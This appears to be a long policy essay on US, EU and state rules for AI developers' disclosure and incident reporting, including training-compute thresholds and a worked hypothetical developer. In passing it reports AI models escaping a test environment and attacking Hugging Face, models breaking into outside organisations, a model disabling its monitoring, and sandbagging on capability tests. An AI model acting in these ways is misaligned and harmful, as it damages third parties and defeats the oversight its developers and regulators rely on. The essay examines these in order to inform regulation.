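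MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to let the National Security Agency examine them after training but before first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and a company would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The review would be mandatory, whereas Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers only voluntary testing. The bill would not affect a model that Larkfield did not release.

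| Instrument | What triggers a report | Who judges | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A current or planned training run above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological data), or a large cluster | A fixed trigger, with the company counting | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal | Revoked January 2025; proposal never made final |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The company counts; the Commission rules on objections and can designate other models | Two weeks after the company meets the line or knows that it will | In force |
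| California SB 53 | For models above 10^26 FLOP, internal-use risk or a critical safety incident | The developer | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule; 15 days for incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | The developer | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | For models above 10^26 FLOP, internal-use risk or a critical safety incident | The developer, under criteria partly set by the Commerce Department | Every three months or on an agreed schedule; 72 hours from reasonable belief for incidents | Bill, under revision |
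| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, capabilities and near misses | The Commerce Secretary designates the models; the developer recognises the events | Seven days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | The Commerce Department sets the rules; the National Security Agency reviews | Before release | Bill, introduced November 2026 |

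### The bills in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. LegiScan's legislative record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no further action up to early September. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The next version is likely to be stricter. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was widening the duty to report incidents and adding disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Larkfield's engineers do something close to this when they let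 a model write code and launch experiments. The full text, which Trahan had not released by the end of November, will determine whether the new duties would apply to a model below 10^26 FLOP. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the new Congress will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

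The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline for the revision would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so a state could keep any law that protects people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Larkfield might then have to report the same stolen model to the federal government within 72 hours and to New York under that state's own definition, but to California only once someone was hurt.

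Technology companies object to that sort of duplication. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that states could each define AI products differently and that small firms would bear the heaviest costs. His point about small firms is weaker for frontier laws, which apply only to companies able to pay for very large training runs. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies a common standard in practice. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was more worried about delay and criticised a proposal to suspend state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

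## Should AI developers judge for themselves?

California leaves much of the judgement about risk and reporting to developers. Developers know their own models best, which is a good reason to let them choose how to manage a model's risks. It is a weaker reason to let them decide whether to tell the government about the model, because a company that knows its model well may still prefer not to report it.

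### The case for trusting developers

California's law grew out of the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues set out in a 2025 report requested by Governor Newsom. They say developers have "distinctive insights and expertise" about their technology, and want the state to draw on that knowledge while making sure others can check the companies' claims. At Larkfield, the engineers who work with the internal model every day would probably notice a new kind of misbehaviour long before an official could write a rule about it.

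The speed of change is another reason to avoid detailed rules. A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, but Congress may need years to amend a law. In Carnegie's report of November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may lock in policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules.

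Neither report argues for leaving developers alone. The Carnegie report says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and recommends that California ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report and is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, who is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before they moved, and a company that only wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to ask government to verify its claims.

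Some in the industry thought even SB 53 went too far. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that developers would spend their time "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection has weakened since September 2025, because AI models have now broken into other companies' computers.

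Reports can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that if Larkfield disclosed how it divided its computing power, rivals might learn of a new training run well before the model's release and speed up their own work. The internal model might also use a published description of its safeguards to get round them.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. If they are right, the need for secrecy justifies keeping reports confidential, but not letting the company choose whether to report. But a company may be most afraid that the regulator itself will dislike what it reads, and confidentiality cannot prevent that.

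They also suggest where to start if a full report is too much to ask. A developer would answer four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for in its models, and what would it do if it saw them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

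Larkfield could answer all four without revealing how its model works. Officials would also learn something from the last answer that they could not learn from the amount of training compute.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that must report bad test results has a reason not to run the tests. Economists analysed this problem for ordinary products long before anyone applied their analysis to AI.

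Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), consider a seller who can test a product without buyers knowing whether the test took place. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers treat silence as a bad sign, because a seller with a good result would have published it. The seller therefore does better by testing and publishing than by staying silent. If the law instead requires sellers to disclose every result and punishes those who hide one, silence becomes believable evidence that the seller never ran a test. The seller can then avoid testing without buyers assuming the worst, so a duty to disclose can leave buyers knowing less than they would if disclosure were voluntary.

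A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell extend the argument to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They find that compulsory disclosure is better for information a company already has, because customers can act on it. But a company that can withhold bad news has more reason to look for information. Either effect can be larger, so voluntary disclosure is sometimes better for society.

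Some invented figures show how this could happen at Larkfield. Suppose a thorough test of the internal model costs $1 million. There is an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result, which would be worth $2 million because Larkfield could show it to customers and insurers. There is a 20 percent chance of an alarming result, which would cost Larkfield $5 million in delays and lost business if it had to report the result, and nothing if it could stay silent.

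| Rule | Larkfield's expected gain or loss from testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is voluntary | 0.8 × $2 million − $1 million = $0.6 million gain | Yes |
| Every result must be reported | 0.8 × $2 million − 0.2 × $5 million − $1 million = $0.4 million loss | No |

With voluntary disclosure, Larkfield's engineers learn of an alarming result and can try to fix the problem, though government never hears about it. Under a duty to disclose, nobody finds out about the problem, including the engineers. The example leaves out what outsiders would infer from Larkfield's silence, which would give Larkfield a further reason to test under the voluntary rule.

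Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar danger in AI, where pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed. The risk is also easy to overstate, because developers run many tests for other reasons, such as finding out whether a model is good enough to sell. It is greatest for tests whose main purpose is to find danger.

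A law can avoid the problem by requiring companies to test as well as report. Liability can also help. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, a disclosure rule makes no difference, because the company gains nothing by hiding a risk. This is less reassuring for AI, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

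People usually make the testing argument against mandatory reporting, but it also counts against any duty that depends on what a company knows, including two of the duties in SB 53. If Larkfield never assesses the risks of its internal model, it has nothing to summarise for the state, and if nobody reads the logs, it discovers no incidents to report. Similarly, DuPont would have had no blood results to withhold if it had never tested its workers.

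A duty to report based on training compute does not have this drawback. Larkfield cannot avoid knowing roughly how many chips it used and for how long, because it has to book and pay for them. Anyone persuaded by the testing argument should therefore be more willing to accept compulsory reports of large training runs than of test results.

### Who defines a significant change?

One argument against letting developers decide what to report is that their commercial interests may bias the decision. Kwon and Casper expect that companies which replace rare and expensive staff with AI will gain a large advantage, and will organise their work to keep it whatever the rules say. They give security as an example. Isolating a powerful internal model from the internet and vetting everyone who can reach it costs money and slows research, so a company that takes these precautions may fall behind one that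 doesn't. A company deciding whether it must report a project faces the same pressure, especially if the report might lead officials to ask for such precautions.

A company that can choose the definitions can avoid reporting without lying. SB 53, for example, lets each large developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may change every day, and that a company can treat each change as unimportant even when the combined effect is large.

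Suppose Larkfield counts a modification as substantial if it raises the model's score on a standard test by more than 10 percent. Its engineers make 30 updates, each raising the score by 2 percent. If Larkfield compares each version with the one before, it never makes a substantial modification, although the final version scores about 81 percent higher than the first. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, the fifth update counts as substantial. Both methods sound reasonable in a policy document, and SB 53 does not say which to use.

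Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. ARI objects that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments, so a developer could declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. ARI adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it has identified in a model already in use.

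Supporters of the law can reply that a company would be embarrassed to publish a framework like that. Charnock and colleagues similarly think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks and reports create a record that people can later hold against them.

A written record restrains a company only if somebody can compare it with what the company does, and outsiders can rarely do that for an internal model. Kwon and Casper note that California receives summaries of internal risk assessments rather than the underlying data, and has no procedure for checking them. An employee could speak up, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks. But the employee would have to recognise the problem, realise that it mattered to regulators and be willing to risk their career.

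The state also learns nothing about the cases a company decides not to report. According to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, an incident report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that decides an event does not qualify files no report, so it never has to explain that decision to the state. The federal policy on dangerous biology research handles this better because it requires written statements that research is not covered, which a board can audit.

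### Two OpenAI models and the word "frontier"

Before any of these laws applied, developers chose what to publish, and most published little about safety. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on disclosure. The average score was 31 percent for disclosing steps to reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on the world.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It did not publish a system card, the document that usually describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The release drew criticism, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

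OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 added little danger. But "frontier" had no fixed meaning, and Willison noted that the new model beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two earlier OpenAI models, on coding tests. Without a system card, outsiders had less evidence to judge whether OpenAI was right not to publish one.

OpenAI broke no reporting law by doing this, because only voluntary pledges applied at the time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect the following January. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a developer can no longer avoid a public report there just by saying that a model is not at the frontier. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether SB 53 would have covered it.

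The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, involved a legal duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". In its safety report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was treating a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This counts in favour of discretion, because OpenAI took precautions that a rule requiring firm proof would not have demanded.

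The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the report released with the model.

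OpenAI wrote the rule, then decided what it meant and whether the model met its conditions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions to decide whether the model met the conditions.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the accusation, if true, could lead to fines. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), describes the framework as a voluntary commitment. That is compatible with the legal requirement, because OpenAI chose what to promise and California law then required it to keep the promise.

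The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other an unreleased, more capable system. They reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly say that they lacked long-range autonomy, whether or not GPT-5.3-Codex had it.

Calvin and other critics also thought that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, at which the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged room for doubt. The definition of Critical refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not say at the time whether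 the model met the definition, but promised a technical report after its review.

Outsiders could argue about either case only because OpenAI had published its framework, which shows the value of the transparency that SB 53 now requires. The law's weakness is that a company can release a model, or keep using one internally, without anyone else approving how it interprets its own framework. California could let developers write their own frameworks and still have an official decide what an unclear clause means.

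### Incidents that came to light in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it said so publicly that week. OpenAI therefore took a week to connect its models with the attack but only days to disclose the connection, well within the 15 days that California allows for incidents its law covers. A stricter reporting deadline would have done little to speed up the disclosure, but better monitoring might have helped.

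On 30 July, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Google confirmed an incident from a May test only in September, after a press report. The gap between an event and its disclosure can reach three or four months. Officials also need the date of discovery to tell whether a company was slow to notice the event or slow to admit it.

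California probably did not require a report of the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the state's reporting requirement covers incidents involving death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means at least 50 deaths, a weapon of mass destruction or more than $1 billion in damage. Some deception by a model also counts, but breaking into another company's computers does not count by itself. The same high threshold applied to Google's test. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

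European rules may have applied to the attack. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering a model's whole life, including the period before release. The duty applies only to models that the EU's AI Act covers, so it is more likely to have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI offered that model in Europe, than to the unreleased system also involved in the attack.

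These cases give some support to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious and embarrassing events that California law probably did not require them to report, which is more than DuPont did under a law that arguably required it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in it. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that a company is willing to report on itself, although it came after the Hugging Face attack had put the whole industry under scrutiny for two weeks.

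California's government has since moved to leave less to developers. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, rest on the principle that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", in the words of Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would require companies to report more types of incident and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

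Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would then learn something about internal models without relying on a company's opinion of their danger. The proposals are not yet law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December. In the same week as the proposals, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can penalise a company after an attack becomes public, but it does not help the state discover undisclosed attacks.

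### How many incidents remain unreported?

The known incidents cannot be used to estimate what share of all incidents companies disclose. They became public because a victim noticed an attack, a journalist found a story or a company chose to speak. If an internal model disabled its monitoring software for an afternoon and touched nothing outside the company, outsiders might find no trace of it, so three known incidents could be most of the total or a small fraction of it.

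California's Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it receives. Its first annual summary is due in 2027 and will combine and anonymise the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. Readers will therefore not learn which companies reported none. Even if they did, they would not know whether such a company had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided that none qualified. CalMatters (2025) notes that the law does not make the incident reports fully public.

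The office could still use its files to estimate how many incidents it is missing, because the public can also report incidents to it. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year and the public separately reports 10, of which companies also reported 4. If those 10 are typical of all incidents, companies are reporting about 40 percent of incidents, and the true total is about 50 (20 divided by 0.4).

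That estimate would probably be too low. Outsiders are most likely to notice incidents that reach somebody else's computers, and companies have the most reason to report those same incidents because they expect them to come out anyway. Companies could be reporting far fewer than 40 percent of the incidents that stay entirely internal, and matching the two sets of reports would not reveal this.

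## Can training compute pick out the right models?

Most laws written for the most advanced AI models start from training compute, because a developer can decide that an incident does not count but can hardly overlook a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Training compute works well for finding large training runs but less well for finding dangerous models, and counting it takes judgement even when the law sets a fixed figure.

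### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure now available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute generally predict text more accurately, a pattern known as a scaling law. Better predictions tend to go with broader abilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. These relationships are all imprecise, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

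They prefer training compute for practical reasons. A company has to plan a large run in detail before spending the money, so it can estimate the compute in advance. It gains little by using less compute to stay under the threshold, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. By contrast, it could lower a benchmark score without changing the model much. The cost of large runs also keeps small firms out of the scheme. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

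Because training compute is a crude measure, they would mostly attach light duties to it. A company whose model exceeded the compute threshold would notify government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a company send a first notice once it has settled how many chips to give the run, typically three to four weeks before training, and fuller reports afterwards. Larkfield would send its first notice in May. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as the authors' own opinion. Heim is one of the four authors, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier paper.

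### Working out the number

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token in training, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. Training compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

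6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut is accurate enough here. Larkfield's internal model, with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^25. The June run, with a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, comes to 2 × 10^26.

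An official could check the Llama figure against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second. If they averaged 40 percent of that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days, which is plausible because large runs usually last two to four months. At 20 percent, it would have taken 134 days. To confirm the figure, the official would need records of the chips' average speed during the run.

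### Capable models below the line

Better data and training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Erben and colleagues cite researchers who raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent by training it further on AI-generated data, using only about 2 percent more training compute. Small models still seem to lack the breadth of large ones, so their maths scores make them look closer to large models than they are.

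OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, but the research institute Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put both models below 10^26. That estimate is rough because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

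More compute does not guarantee a better model either. xAI's Grok 4 still had the largest known training run in July 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model underlying its reasoning model R1 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama. None of DeepSeek's models appears on Epoch's list of 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP.

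Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer, for instance by writing out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. This adds nothing to training compute. Erben and colleagues leave this extra computing out of their count because they expect it to happen after the model has left the developer. That reason doesn't apply to internal use, where Larkfield is both developer and customer. If Larkfield gave its internal model ten times as much computing power per task, the model's training compute would still be 6 × 10^25.

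How much these gaps matter depends on the purpose of the trigger. If government wants to learn early about new abilities, a high compute threshold can work, because companies have tended to spend their efficiency gains on still larger models, though GPT-5 is an exception. If government wants to know about every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, and it will cover more and more ordinary models.

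Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute no longer reliably predicts a model's ability. Erben and colleagues reply that the European Commission can designate a smaller model that the compute test misses. This is a reasonable answer in Europe, but the FRONTIER Act would not give American officials that power.

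### What goes into the count?

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They note that later training usually adds about 1 percent to the total, and that remeasuring every revised version would be a heavy burden. But they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. The share of compute spent on later training has also grown, reaching about 20 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Californian law counts later training. If it didn't, Larkfield could keep improving its internal model indefinitely without reaching 10^26.

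The choice of what to count can greatly change the total in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99 percent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would also count the practice, because the moves were of little use for training any other model.

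Suppose Larkfield uses its finished June model to teach a small one, which has 50 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the large model over the same number of tokens takes another 2 × 10^25. The large model can teach in either of these ways:

- It supplies its own prediction for each token, and the small model learns to imitate it. This is a form of distillation. Erben and colleagues would include the large model's work, which makes the total 2.3 × 10^25.
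- It writes 10 trillion tokens of text that any model could learn from, known as synthetic data. They would leave the large model's work out, so the total stays at 3 × 10^24.

The first total is above the European threshold and the second is far below it, although the two small models might be about equally capable. The AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted, so the Commission could reject the second total. Until officials settle such questions, a developer can choose the training method, or the reading of the rule, that keeps its model out of the scheme.

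When a model is close to the threshold, the method of estimation can decide whether it must be reported. Estimates based on hardware differ from those based on parameters by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a company might calculate 8 × 10^25 one way and 1.1 × 10^26 the other. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and take their geometric mean, here about 9.4 × 10^25, which would put this model just below the American threshold. Most models will not be so close, and a company that has to show its calculations has much less freedom than one that only has to say whether its model is "sensitive".

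### How many notices would government receive?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have exceeded each training compute threshold. They projected the computing power available for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

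| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The number of models above the lower threshold seems to be roughly on course. Epoch counted 33 up to mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Progress above 10^26 is harder to judge because only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates that high, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

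The list is too old to test the forecasts for 2026, and other evidence is mixed. Epoch's forecast assumed the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, but the largest known run has barely grown since Grok-3 in February 2025. But developers often keep their figures secret, and they have plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. One million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's, each above the European threshold.

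An agency could read the number of notices that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would produce. The median forecast implies about 32 new models above the threshold in 2026 and 48 in 2028, or less than one a week. The top of the range implies about two a week in 2028. British officials already handle more than a thousand investment notices a year. The forecasts leave out unreleased models and most revised versions, but even if every model had ten reportable versions, the median forecast for 2028 would imply about 480 notices.

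Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, partly because officials could not evaluate every model above 10^25. The higher threshold would also end the automatic notice for nearly every model on Epoch's list that has a numerical compute estimate. Reading a notice takes much less work than testing a model thoroughly, so if testing is the bottleneck, the Commission could keep the notices and test fewer models.

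### Checking the figures and finding hidden runs

Officials can check a company's declared training compute by comparing its hardware-based and parameter-based estimates with each other and with its electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller gap is weak evidence either way, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two and a dishonest company could make its false figures agree.

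The billing records of firms that rent out chips could expose a false compute figure. But a developer can split a training run between several of these firms, or belong to the same corporate group as its supplier. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need the developer's consent or help from other governments.

An undeclared run is harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest making chip-rental firms identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and protecting employees who report violations. Officials could also map the large computing clusters, which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report. If the map showed that Larkfield controlled enough chips for the June run, an official could ask how Larkfield used them that month.

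Another suggestion is to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but this works badly for unusually efficient models. Epoch's own method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An official relying on that estimate would have suspected DeepSeek of hiding more than three-quarters of its training. The method also does not work for internal models that outsiders cannot test. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

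### Other triggers

The table applies several possible triggers to Larkfield, using Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices for the cost of chips.

| Trigger | June run | Internal model | When Larkfield can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Before training |
| More than a tenth of the largest known run | Covered | Covered for now | Before training, but the line can move |
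| More than $70 million spent on chips for the run | Covered, at about $140 million | Not covered, at about $42 million | Before training |
| A dangerous result in a capability test | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | After training and testing |
| Use of AI to develop new models | Covered if the internal model helps to build it | Covered | During the work |

Setting the reporting threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would keep the number of notices steady. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, just low enough to cover Larkfield's internal model. If a rival then announced a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and no longer cover the internal model, although the model would be no less dangerous. Companies would also have a reason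 to time their announcements to move the threshold.

A spending threshold is easier for legislators to understand, but they would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Computing also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year according to Erben and colleagues. After five years, $70 million would buy about 4.5 times as much compute, so a fixed dollar threshold would miss runs well above 10^26. A test based on the whole company's spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, avoids measuring each model. It could cover all of Larkfield's internal models at once, though someone would still have to decide which ones to describe.

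Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, so Heim and Koessler want them as a second stage. They work poorly as a first stage because nobody can run them before the model exists. Scores also vary with the wording of the questions. A company that would have to report a dangerous result has a reason not to test for one, and it can train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

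The October 2026 proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials could then learn about Larkfield's internal model, which a 10^26 compute threshold misses, and about a use that may matter more than the model's size. Because many software companies now write code with AI, such a law would probably also need a spending or compute threshold to limit it to the largest developers. Larkfield might still dispute whether a model that only corrects typing errors in training code is helping to develop a new one, but an official could check its answer against logs of what the model had done.

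## Should a government agency choose the models?

An official with the power to designate individual models could bring Larkfield's internal model into a reporting scheme even though the model falls below 10^26 FLOP. In June 2026 the United States adopted a version of this idea, in which an intelligence agency decides which models matter but developers can choose not to submit them. Ten days later, the government used a much blunter power to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

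### What government can know that a developer cannot

Larkfield can test its own models but not its rivals' unreleased ones. Suppose its internal model and new models at two other companies have all begun to find an unusual kind of software flaw. Each company might treat this as a curiosity. An agency that had tested all three models would know that the ability was spreading and could warn the software's makers.

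Government also has secret information about threats. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists government assets that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in defending against cyber, biological and nuclear attacks. If officials knew that a hostile state was probing the software that runs American power stations, they would worry more about a model that was good at breaking into it. However honest, Larkfield could not make that judgement because it would not know about the threat.

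The third argument is that government answers to voters for public safety, while a company's managers answer mainly to its owners. OpenAI itself writes that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. The company has something to gain, because it wants the federal scheme to replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that no state can fully match the expertise and access needed to test the most advanced systems.

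In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) replies that government still lacks assured access to the models, the latest testing methods and enough people who understand them, most of whom work for the developers. Government secrets are also hard to use, because the testers would need security clearances and the intelligence agencies would need a way to pass them the material. The case for government is therefore a good reason to build an agency that could choose well, but a weaker reason to rely on today's agencies.

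### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after postponing it in May. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the May draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release, but the signed order allows 30. The White House's published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process.

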